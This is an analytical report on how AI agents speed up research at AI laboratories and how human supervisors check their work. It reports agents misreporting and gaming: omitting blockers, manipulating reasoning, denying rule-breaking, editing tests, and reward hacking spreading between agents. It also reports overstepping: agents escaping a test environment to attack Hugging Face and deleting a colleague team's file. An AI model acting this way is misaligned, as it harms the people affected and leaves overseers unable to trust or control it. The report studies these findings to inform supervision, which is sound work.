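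All these studies include agents that are already somewhat old. Most of the open-source projects in Agarwal and colleagues' study adopted agents between April and July 2025, and the data end that November. Microsoft's data end in April 2026. The data in Chen and Stratton's revision run to August 2026, but its estimates cover the whole period since each firm adopted agents, so they combine results from the latest tools and much weaker ones.

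## Inside the AI laboratories: OpenAI's "research intern"

AI laboratories can use their own models before anyone else, including some they never release, so their experience should show what the newest agents can do. In September 2026 OpenAI said it had reached its goal of building an "automated research intern". It estimated that by October its agents were finishing 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, with no human help along the way. The effect of such agents on a laboratory's overall progress is less certain. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, while Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up.

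### What OpenAI means by an intern

OpenAI announced its goal of building a "research intern" in the autumn of 2025. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026), published on September 6, defines a research intern as "a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction". The definition includes work that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI's next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028. In *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, Kahn (2026) describes this as a system that could choose its own research questions and run experiments with less supervision.

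The definition has no minimum success rate, and it allows for human help because the intern works under direction. OpenAI both wrote the definition and judged whether its agents met it, so the data behind the announcement are more informative than the announcement itself.

The most quoted figure is that by mid-August OpenAI's research organization used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. Until June, its agents had run for fewer hours in total than its people worked. *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* (Jungco, 2026) converts the figure to 24.8 hours of agent running time per eight-hour human day, including subagents, the helpers that an agent starts by itself. The figure measures how long agents ran, not how much they produced, although Kahn presents it as more than three days of research output per human day. For example, a researcher who gives three agents the same problem for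 eight hours and keeps only the best answer adds three workdays to the count.

A drop in requests for human help is better evidence that the agents are useful. OpenAI found that daily posts had declined in one of the main internal channels where its researchers ask other teams for technical support. As far as OpenAI knows, the questions did not move to another channel staffed by people. Several teams that held office hours for researchers with broken experiments also saw attendance fall, and one stopped holding them. The researchers could still have asked a colleague, so they presumably found the agents' answers good enough, or at least quicker to get. The number of posts doesn't measure how many of those answers were right.

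OpenAI also sorted the agents' output by research phase, using Epoch AI's list: deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analyzing and communicating. Agents did more of every kind of work in August than in January, with notable growth in technical help and in monitoring training runs (the long computations that produce a model). High-level planning remained a minimal share of their work. People still set the priorities and judged which results to pursue, as one would expect of researchers working with an intern.

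The agents also needed a lot of direction. Over the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that the agents completed successfully.

### The November figures

In November OpenAI published a second report, also titled *Research acceleration* (2026) but subtitled *The jagged frontier*. This one gave estimates of success without intervention, which EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) summarizes:

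| Time the task would take a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

In seven months, the rate doubled for the shorter tasks and nearly tripled for the longer ones. Still, the agents failed at or needed help with nearly two-thirds of the tasks that would take a person a full working day. OpenAI's definition of an intern includes work lasting a few days, which is longer than any task in the table.

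The type of work mattered more than its length. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code for inference and serving, the software that runs a finished model and delivers its answers to users. Monitoring a run is repetitive and has fairly clear warning signs, such as a sudden rise in error. Serving code has to be correct, fast and compatible with a large existing system. METR's developer trials found a similar difficulty with large, mature codebases.

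Researchers also told OpenAI about poor code and poor analysis from the agents. In a laboratory, poor analysis is probably more dangerous than poor code, because a researcher knows at once when code crashes, but a wrong explanation of why an experiment failed can lead to weeks of experiments on the wrong question.

### How a classifier estimated success

OpenAI used a language model, not human graders, to assess these tasks. Its September report describes this "agentic classifier" as an agent that examines records of other agents' work. For each task, the classifier estimated how long a person would have needed, looked for evidence of the outcome, and judged whether the agent had succeeded. It also identified the tasks in which a person had intervened. OpenAI then calculated success rates for groups of tasks of similar length, leaving out any whose outcome the classifier could not determine.

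Leaving out the uncertain cases could distort the rates considerably. Suppose researchers delegate 100 tasks and the classifier can determine the outcome of 60. If agents succeeded at 28 of those, the reported rate is 47%. If they succeeded at only 8 of the other 40, the true rate is 36%. The true rate could also be higher than the reported one, for example if researchers complain about failures but say nothing when a result is fine. Tasks with an obvious outcome, such as code that runs or crashes, are probably easier to classify than a literature summary or a plan, so the rates may reflect performance on those tasks more than on summaries or plans.

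The task lengths are also uncertain. The model METR used to estimate task lengths from transcripts usually gave higher figures than METR's staff did. If OpenAI's classifier also overestimates, some tasks in the two-to-four-hour band would take a person only one or two hours.

Researchers did not delegate the same work in March and October, which further complicates comparing the two months. An agent that succeeds at 79% of monitoring tasks and 25% of serving tasks would have an overall success rate of 36% if one task in five were monitoring and the rest were serving. If three in five were monitoring, the rate would be 57%, even though the agent had not improved at either. Monitoring did grow notably between January and August.

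Researchers may also have delegated harder work as they came to trust the agents, which would hide some of the improvement. And they may have learned to write better instructions, which would make the agents more useful without making the model more capable.

A change in the mix of tasks probably doesn't explain the whole rise. If the rates for types of work apply to the two-to-four-hour band, the 23% for all such tasks in March was lower than the rate for serving code alone in October, which a shift between monitoring and serving could not produce. To separate the effects properly, OpenAI could give old and new agents the same sample of past tasks and have researchers grade the results without knowing which agent produced them.

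### What 46% saves

The break-even rule turns a success rate into time. Assume a task takes 180 minutes by hand, with 10 minutes to brief the agent and 30 to check its work. If the researcher has to redo every failure from scratch, the average time at October's success rate is

**10 + 30 + 0.54 × 180 = 137 minutes,**

a saving of 43 minutes, or about a quarter. The table applies the same assumptions to the other rates.

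| Success rate | Average time | Time saved |
|---|---|---|
| 23% (March, two to four hours) | 179 minutes | 1 minute |
| 46% (October, two to four hours) | 137 minutes | 43 minutes |
| 25% (October, serving code) | 175 minutes | 5 minutes |
| 79% (October, monitoring runs) | 78 minutes | 102 minutes |

In March, then, delegating such a task would have saved almost nothing, because the agents had to succeed more than 22% of the time to be worth using and their success rate was just above that. This may help explain why use grew so quickly afterwards, since small improvements near the break-even point can make a tool worth using. Even with an October agent, a researcher gains little from delegating the wrong kind of task, as the serving-code row shows.

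Longer tasks take longer to brief and check. If a six-hour task needs 20 minutes of briefing and an hour of checking, delegating it takes the researcher an average of 314 minutes at October's 35% success rate, which saves 46 minutes. At March's 13%, it takes 393 minutes, and the researcher loses about half an hour.

Assuming that researchers must fully redo every failed task is pessimistic, because OpenAI's measure counts a task as a success only if nobody intervened. If a researcher spent perhaps a few minutes telling an agent that it was using the wrong dataset, and the agent then finished the job correctly, the 46% excludes that task. Over the whole six months, people intervened in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. If the same was true in March, the agents completed more than 26% of all tasks of that length that month, compared with the 13% they finished unaided.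 Even a failed attempt can leave behind a working test or a list of causes that the researcher can rule out.

If half of the tasks outside the 46% need only a 30-minute correction and the other half need a full redo, the average falls to 40 + 0.27 × 30 + 0.27 × 180 = 97 minutes, which nearly doubles the saving. OpenAI could narrow this range by publishing how much time its researchers spend on each intervention.

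The rule also leaves out the cost of the agent's work, which is high at OpenAI. In mid-August the median researcher by agent use used more than $600 of computing a day at list prices, and the top tenth used more than $7,000. By October the median was $2,400. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) puts the heaviest use at up to $23,000 a day. If the agents save the median researcher four hours a day, each hour saved costs $600 at the October rate. That could still be worth paying to save a skilled AI researcher's time, but few other employers would pay it for a junior assistant.

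OpenAI doesn't pay list prices for its own models, so its real cost is lower. But the chips that run agents could otherwise train models or serve customers, and researchers also need computing power for their experiments.

Some failures have much worse consequences than having to redo the work. Kahn reports that, weeks before the September announcement, a group of OpenAI's agents broke out of a testing environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. On July 20, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI temporarily shut down the service that provides isolated environments for training. It also paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on the newest models it planned to release. A supervisor who only checks finished work would notice such behavior too late, so the people running these agents also have to restrict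 what the agents can access and monitor them while they work.

### Whether Anthropic is moving twice as fast

A laboratory could save many hours on individual tasks without improving its models any faster, just as firms can write more code without finishing much more work. OpenAI expects overall progress to lag behind its figures for code and experiments, because the tasks hardest to automate will take up more of researchers' time.

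METR examined this wider question at Anthropic. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked there from August 12 to October 29, 2026. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on test scores, staffing, AI use and the computing power used to train models. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR took no payment, but Anthropic let METR use its models for free, mostly to analyze data.

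METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times the old rate. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, this score has risen 1.9 times as fast as before (confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

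Other reasonable analyses of the scores gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR offers two explanations for the lower figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make the recent rise look steeper than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do, in which case its scores could be the better guide to real progress.

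The choice of models matters as well. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the public models alone could fit a steady trend with a single jump, at the Mythos model. The acceleration is much clearer once the unreleased models are included, and outsiders can't test those. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build more capable successors.)

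METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration, and is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain it. If the pace doubled, that share means AI alone would have raised it to about 1.8 times the old rate. With the 1.4 estimate, the figure is about 1.3. METR had no decisive evidence for the 80%, and Anthropic's staff disagreed among themselves. In informal Slack polls, some put their speed-up as high as 12 times, but METR gave these answers little weight because people had not thought about them carefully. METR's own earlier trial had also shown that developers can badly misjudge their speed.

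The assessment is hard to check because much of the evidence is missing from it. Anthropic could decline METR's requests and remove any non-public information from the published version. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other AI developers move faster. METR was free to share its main conclusions, and it included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. METR also warns that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations.

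An outsider therefore has to trust METR's judgment to infer a doubling caused largely by AI from a benchmark trend. There is some reason to trust METR, because it published the trial that found developers were slower with AI. According to Mowshowitz, its team had not expected to find a substantial acceleration, and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. The public evidence supports some acceleration, but it is also consistent with a much smaller one than METR's headline figure.

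Grendel1209 (2026) argues in a LessWrong comment, *Grendel1209's Shortform*, that OpenAI's November data count against METR's conclusion. OpenAI's models are not far behind Anthropic's, so a large benefit from AI should be visible at OpenAI too. Agent use there had risen about nine- or tenfold since July, and a naive reading of lines of code per contributor would suggest an eightfold productivity gain. Yet the number of experiments per researcher had almost stopped rising.

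This is a reasonable objection, though the number of experiments is an imperfect measure of progress. It depends on how much computing power is available, and one large, well-designed experiment can be more useful than ten small ones. In August the number was the highest since OpenAI began tracking it in January 2025, but OpenAI's computing power had also grown, so neither the rise nor the later plateau is much evidence about the agents by itself. The comparison still makes it harder to treat the growth in code as a sign of equally fast research.

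### Google DeepMind's different answer

Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that AI had not significantly sped up its progress. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), AI wrote most of the laboratory's production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. DeepMind's internal index of model capability had risen at a steady rate. Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, and the company attributed the higher score to more computing power and organizational investment.

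A month later, however, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains, in an interview covered by The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The agents may have improved in the meantime, or he may have used the term loosely for any help that AI gives to researchers. The October report is better evidence, at least for the period it covers, because his remark came without a comparable measurement.

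The three laboratories' results conflict less than they seem to. OpenAI's success rates describe single tasks, and an agent could finish 46% of them while overall progress stays steady, if computing power or good ideas are in short supply. Anthropic and Google DeepMind seem to differ in their overall pace. They may use agents differently, or the difference may come from their using different indexes. METR's range of 1.1 to 2.9 shows how much such choices matter.

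All three companies also have reasons both to overstate and to understate their progress. They sell AI tools and benefit from stories about productive agents, but a company that reports rapid acceleration invites closer regulation and may trigger its own safety rules. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models it had on July 15 was low, but thinks those models had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

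### Whether "junior" still fits

METR usually measures how much an agent can do by its time horizon, which Kwa, West and colleagues introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). They timed skilled people on a set of tasks and gave the same tasks to AI models. A model's 50% time horizon is how long people take on tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. A model with a four-hour horizon has about an even chance of completing a job that takes an expert four hours, regardless of how long the model itself takes.

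A supervisor usually wants better odds than that, so METR also publishes an 80% horizon, taken from the same fitted curve. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* notes that this horizon is always much shorter and is more useful for deciding what to hand over without review.

OpenAI's figures illustrate how large the gap can be. Fitting the same general kind of curve to its two October rates gives a 50% horizon of a little over two hours for unaided research work, but an 80% horizon of only about a quarter of an hour. These estimates are rough, because the curve is fitted to only two points and the 80% figure lies far outside the range they cover. If they are roughly right, an agent could often complete a two-hour task and still not be reliable enough to leave unsupervised on a much shorter one.

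These horizons are not comparable with METR's, because METR mostly uses software tasks with clear criteria for success, on which an agent can check its own work. Agents do best on such tasks. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's evidence on publicly available models. METR finds that the models now succeed at long tasks whose results can be checked but lag on tasks that call for judgment and give no clear feedback, and that their abilities have become harder to measure. Any time horizon is hard to measure partly because it requires tasks longer than the models can manage, and somebody has to establish how long those tasks take people.

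*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* also found that leading agents performed poorly on open-ended research problems. The paper leaves open whether this will hold back AI progress, since a laboratory might advance quickly through well-defined tasks alone. At Anthropic, METR found that AI had not yet independently carried out any major, high-impact part of model training, but estimated that AI was responsible for most of the acceleration. Many small contributions could explain both findings.

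The same pattern appears outside the laboratories. The Decoder's *AI coding agents can modernize research software* covers a field report by OpenAI and academic partners on eight attempts to update aging scientific programs. The agents could repair the code and speed it up, but they couldn't judge whether the science was right. As a result, much of the human work moved from programming to verifying results.

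"Junior" therefore no longer describes how much an agent can do. A junior assistant can't finish a day's technical work while the supervisor is in a meeting, or run as several copies at once. The word still describes the agent's position fairly well, because someone more experienced has to choose the problem, notice when the work is going wrong, and decide whether to believe the result. The comparison is least accurate on reliability. A person who can complete an eight-hour task can nearly always be trusted with simple ones, but it isn't safe to assume that of an agent.

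Supervisors may also find it harder to see why an agent did something. Kahn reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, considers the written reasoning of advanced models an increasingly poor guide to their intentions. GPT-6 Astra can manipulate its written reasoning, and models can complete some complex tasks without writing any. A supervisor who can't rely on the agent's explanation has to spend more time checking the work itself. At 24.8 hours of agent running time per human day, even ten minutes of checking for each hour would take more than four hours, about half of the researcher's working day.

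## The supervisor: experiments on skill and checking

Checking an agent's work helps only if the supervisor can recognize a mistake. In a randomized trial, programmers who used AI while working with an unfamiliar library scored 50% on a quiz about it, compared with 67% for those without AI. The gap was widest on questions about finding bugs. The session lasted about an hour, so the trial can't show how years of delegation affect an experienced supervisor. Supervisors also can't rely on agents to admit failures. In tests published in December 2026, agents cheated in 0.8% to 62.8% of runs, depending on the model.

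### Learning a library with and without AI

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 programmers two tasks in Trio, a Python library that none of them had used. Trio lets a program do other things while it waits for something, such as a reply from a server. The first task was to write a timer that prints every passing second while other functions run. The second was to retrieve records and handle any that were missing.

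Everyone could read the instructions and search the web. Half of the programmers, chosen at random, also had a chat assistant running GPT-4o, which could see their code and would write a complete, correct solution if asked. All the programmers had up to 35 minutes and were supposed to work as fast as they could, though Anthropic, where Tamkin works, says they knew a quiz would follow. The quiz had 14 questions on debugging, reading code and the ideas behind the library. Nobody was allowed to use AI for it, and the researchers watched screen recordings to check that people followed this rule. In the first two pilots, 35% and 25% of the people who were supposed to work without AI had used it.

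The averages of 50% and 67% come from InfoQ (2026). The paper also gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15 percentage points rather than 17, but the difference is statistically significant either way. The gap is 0.74 standard deviations, which means that if the scores follow a bell curve, a random programmer from the group without AI would outscore a random one from the AI group about 70% of the time.

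The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The time limit may have hidden some of the benefit, because four of the 26 programmers without AI ran out of time on the second task and everyone with AI finished it.

Shen and Tamkin think the programmers without AI learned more because they made more mistakes and had to fix them. The median programmer ran into three errors in the group without AI and one in the group with it. Some of these errors were typing slips, but programmers learned something about Trio from others, such as the warning that appears when a program sets up a piece of work and never runs it. This would explain why the gap between the groups was largest on debugging questions. The researchers had not planned the comparison by question type, so it is weaker evidence than the overall score.

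Anthropic describes the participants as mostly junior, but 29 of the 52 had been coding for at least seven years. The group without AI scored higher at every level of experience. This result matters for supervisors because a senior engineer who delegates work in an unfamiliar library is in much the same position as these programmers.

### Ways of using AI that preserved learning

Shen and Tamkin sorted 24 people in the AI group by how they had used the assistant:

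| Use of the assistant | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had it repeatedly debug or verify their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Had it write code, then asked about the code | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
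| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |

People who had the assistant write everything finished about three and a half minutes faster than the average programmer without AI, who took 23 minutes. The two who then asked questions about the code saved no time but got the highest scores. The four who had the assistant fix one error after another were the slowest and learned the least.

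The groups are tiny, and people chose how to use the assistant. Those who asked about concepts may have been more curious or known more to begin with, and so might have done well on the quiz anyway. To find out whether asking such questions helps, researchers would have to assign people at random to ask them.

Nine people typed out the assistant's code by hand, and nine others pasted it. The two groups had about the same quiz scores, but those who pasted were the fastest, while those who typed took about as long as people without AI. A supervisor who wants to understand a change would do better to ask why it works, or to predict what it will do before running it, than to retype it.

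### What an hour can show

In *How does AI impact skill formation?*, Goedecke questions whether the trial proves that AI makes people slower and dumber, as some readers had concluded. The trial doesn't show that people using AI were slower, and its quiz measured what participants had learned about one library, not whether they had lost any skill they already had. They took the quiz straight after the task, and those who learned more might have forgotten most of it a month later.

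The comparison also doesn't include a human assistant, as Shen and Tamkin acknowledge. A senior engineer who hands a Trio task to a junior colleague doesn't learn Trio either, but the colleague does, and can answer questions about the code next year. When a model does the work, perhaps nobody on the team learns anything.

The assistant in the trial was a chatbot, and Shen and Tamkin expect coding agents to reduce learning further because agents need even less input from the person. *(Im)Paired Programming*, a later paper, at least broadly supports this, since its full title includes the finding that coding agents "Improve Productivity but Harm Understanding".

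Longer studies are scarce. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) explains that companies' usage records contain millions of observations but usually no measure of learning, while experiments measure learning in about a thousand people at most. One partial exception is *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026), which followed 10,419 users of the programming-contest site Codeforces from 2018 to 2025 and measured a pattern in their practice records that it links to AI use. A stronger pattern was associated with slower improvement among ordinary users, but not among those who had qualified for the main international contests, where AI is banned, probably because people who used AI instead of practicing rarely qualified. But this is a correlation, and users who were already losing interest may have turned to AI.

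### Giving up sooner

Finding a fault in someone else's work takes patience as well as knowledge. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) tested whether brief AI help makes people give up sooner. In their first experiment, online participants worked through 12 fraction problems, either alone or with GPT-5 in a sidebar. The researchers had given the model the solutions, so participants could get the right answer by typing "answer?". The sidebar then disappeared without warning, and everyone did three more problems unaided.

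People who had used the AI solved 57% of those three problems and skipped 20%, while people who had worked alone throughout solved 74% and skipped 11%. The gap in problems solved is 0.45 standard deviations but is probably inflated. Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who had solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, and a person who couldn't do fractions could meet that threshold by asking the AI. Together with an attention check, this rule removed 43 of the 163 people working alone but only 6 of the 191 with AI, so the AI group kept more of its weaker members.

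The second experiment fixed this with a short test before anyone had AI. Among the remaining 585 people, those with AI solved 71% of the final problems and those without solved 77%, a gap of 0.20 standard deviations. The gap in percentage points was about a third of the first experiment's but still statistically significant. The difference in skipping, 10% against 7%, was not significant. A third experiment, with about 200 people, tested reading comprehension. Together, the experiments found that people with AI performed worse and gave up more, but the two on fractions provide better evidence of worse performance than of giving up.

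As in the Trio trial, results differed with how people used the AI:

| Group in the second experiment | Share of AI group | Solved unaided | Skipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked without AI throughout | – | 77% | 7% |
| Had AI, mostly asked for answers | 61% | 65% | 13% |
| Had AI, asked for hints or clarification | 27% | 76% | 5% |
| Had AI, reported not using it | 12% | 89% | 7% |

The people who asked for hints did about as well as those without AI. The last row is a reason for caution about concluding that hints are harmless and answers are harmful. The people in that row worked in essentially the same way as the group without AI, but their solve rate was 12 percentage points higher, so better problem-solvers were probably more likely to ignore the assistant. Some of the answer-seekers' weakness may also have predated the experiment, although all the groups had done about equally well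 on the three easy problems beforehand.

The participants also had little reason to try, since their pay did not depend on their answers and they could skip problems without penalty. An engineer who is accountable for a faulty release has more at stake. Still, *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) found a similar pattern with logic puzzles. People used AI more when access cost less, and those who asked for it did worse once they no longer had it.

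### Whether people catch the mistakes

People in the Trio trial and the fraction experiments did not need to catch the AI's errors, because the assistant had the right answers. Dell'Acqua and colleagues' experiment with management consultants comes closer to testing whether people catch errors, because GPT-4 handled their problem badly. On balance, using the model led about one consultant in four to a wrong answer instead of a right one, even though the task was within their own field.

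Scientists who write software may be more exposed to such errors than professional programmers. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) says that scientists write much of their own research software and that their testing is informal or absent by conventional standards. It cites a 2024 survey of more than 6,000 researchers at two German organizations, in which 43.2% used AI to write code.

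*A survey of generative AI adoption and perceived productivity among scientists* (2025) cites earlier observations of programmers who accepted generated code without verifying or understanding it. It also hypothesizes that scientists with no testing or review in place are especially likely to feel productive with AI. Testing reveals failures that take time to repair, so a scientist who skips it finishes sooner but may never learn that a result is wrong. METR's developers misjudged their speed even though they had reviewers.

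Software engineers describe a similar shift towards trusting AI. In *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026), they reported reading documentation less when they use AI. The results also suggest that they break problems into parts less often and trust AI-written code more than code written by people. These findings are based on the engineers' own impressions. Reading less documentation may be harmless if the model explains the library correctly, but an engineer who has only the model's explanation has nothing to check it against.

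A team can measure how well it checks AI drafts by planting errors in them. Suppose someone hides 20 errors in a batch, and a reviewer who doesn't know where they are finds 12 of them along with 9 real errors. The reviewer catches about 60% of errors, so the batch probably contained about 9 / 0.6 = 15 real ones, of which about 6 remain. This estimate is rough because only 20 errors were planted. The true catch rate could be from 36% to 81%, which would leave between 2 and 16 real errors. The method also works only if the planted errors are as hard to find as the model's own. Catching a misspelled name doesn't show that a reviewer would notice a citation that doesn't support its claim. Someone also has to remove the planted errors afterwards.

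### What developers did when agents arrived

Evidence from real projects is more encouraging. In a study of 669 developers, Awan looked for automation complacency, the tendency to watch a machine less closely once it usually works. The study tracked 11 measures of coding, testing and review across 103 code repositories. The comparison group was 228 developers in repositories with no agent activity.

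The developers put in about as much coding effort as before, tested a little more and wrote much longer pull request descriptions. Their reviews became quicker, less detailed and more permissive. The greater permissiveness would be consistent with complacency, but reviews in the comparison repositories also became more permissive.

That result is stronger evidence against blaming agents than against blaming AI in general. Developers in the comparison repositories could have used a chatbot or an AI code editor without leaving any trace, and this might have contributed to the wider trend. The study also can't show whether developers understood their code any better. Models are good at writing long descriptions and extra tests, so both could increase without anyone thinking harder about the change.

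More permissive reviews are a problem for projects that rely on review to catch an agent's mistakes. But reviews did not become more permissive everywhere. At the 718 firms in Chen and Stratton's study, reviews took longer after agents arrived, and reviewers asked for more changes. Paid reviewers at companies may have more time or stricter rules than open-source maintainers.

### Whether agents report obstacles

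A supervisor who can't judge the work directly depends more on the agent's account of it. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reported that the two new models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most tests of whether a model behaves as intended, and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. But in two tests they more often failed to mention something that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) calls this "blocker deception". Extra instructions in Codex substantially reduce these omissions.

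An unreported obstacle is hard to spot from the finished work. Suppose an agent has to add up a year's sales from 12 monthly files, and the August file is missing. If it adds up the other 11 and says nothing, every number the supervisor checks against a file will match, but the total will be wrong. To catch this, the supervisor has to count the files. With a research report, the supervisor can ask for a list of the pages the agent tried and failed to open. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) included a broken search tool among its tests for deceptive behavior towards users.

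It also helps to tell the agent in advance that an incomplete result is acceptable as long as the agent reports what is missing. OpenAI's experience with Codex suggests that instructions meaningfully reduce omissions, but they don't eliminate them, so someone still has to compare the result with the inputs.

### How often agents cheat

Agents can also do worse than leave something out. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company launched in December 2026, measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Its score is the average share of runs with cheating across 25 scenarios, and it covers 20 models. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) gives the extremes, and Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, gives more of the results in between:

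| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Cheating here includes tampering with whatever scores the work, reaching the goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. Faisal describes a scenario in which an agent had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report. A supervisor who checked only the free space would have thought the job went well.

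The differences between neighboring models are uncertain. Claude Opus 5.5 also scored 4.1%, with a confidence interval from 1.2% to 7.8%, so it might be nearly as good as GPT-6.2 Astra or about as bad as Gemini 4 Neon. But the gap between the top and bottom of the table is far too large to be due to chance. Gray Swan sells private evaluations to AI developers, though it says it pays for the public ones itself.

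The rates don't translate directly to everyday work, where a job may offer more or fewer opportunities to cheat than these scenarios. If they did apply, a supervisor who delegated 20 independent tasks to GPT-6.2 Astra would have about a 15% chance of getting at least one result obtained by cheating. The chance would be 57% with Claude Fable 5.2, and with Gemini 3.8 Flash it would be almost certain. Even the safest model therefore needs some checking over a few weeks of regular use, and the differences between models make choosing one part of supervision.

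Asking an agent afterwards whether it broke the rules is not a dependable check. The UK government's AI Security Institute tested models on cybersecurity tasks with explicit limits and found cheating in every one of its capability evaluations (*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*). The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports cheating rates of 14.1% for GPT-5.4 and 9.1% for Claude 4.7 Opus, over 475 runs each, and says most models would not admit to wrongdoing when asked. These are older models, and tasks that involve breaking into systems probably invite more rule-breaking than office work does, but a false denial does the same harm to a supervisor in either setting.

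Tests that an agent can read are a weak safeguard too. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six leading models. When agents knew that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before they had seen any other agent's work. A supervisor can make cheating harder by hiding a few tests from the agent and running them at the end. It also helps to check which files the agent changed, because an agent asked to repair a program has little reason to edit the tests used to check the repair.

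Cheating spread quickly once agents could see each other's work. Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat succeed, 94% also cheated, and 70% cheated again on a new problem, compared with 32% of agents that had seen an empty record. Even when an AI reviewer had turned down a teammate's cheat and it was labelled "rejected", 34% of agents still cheated. Someone who runs several agents on a shared project should therefore delete rejected shortcuts from the record the agents read.
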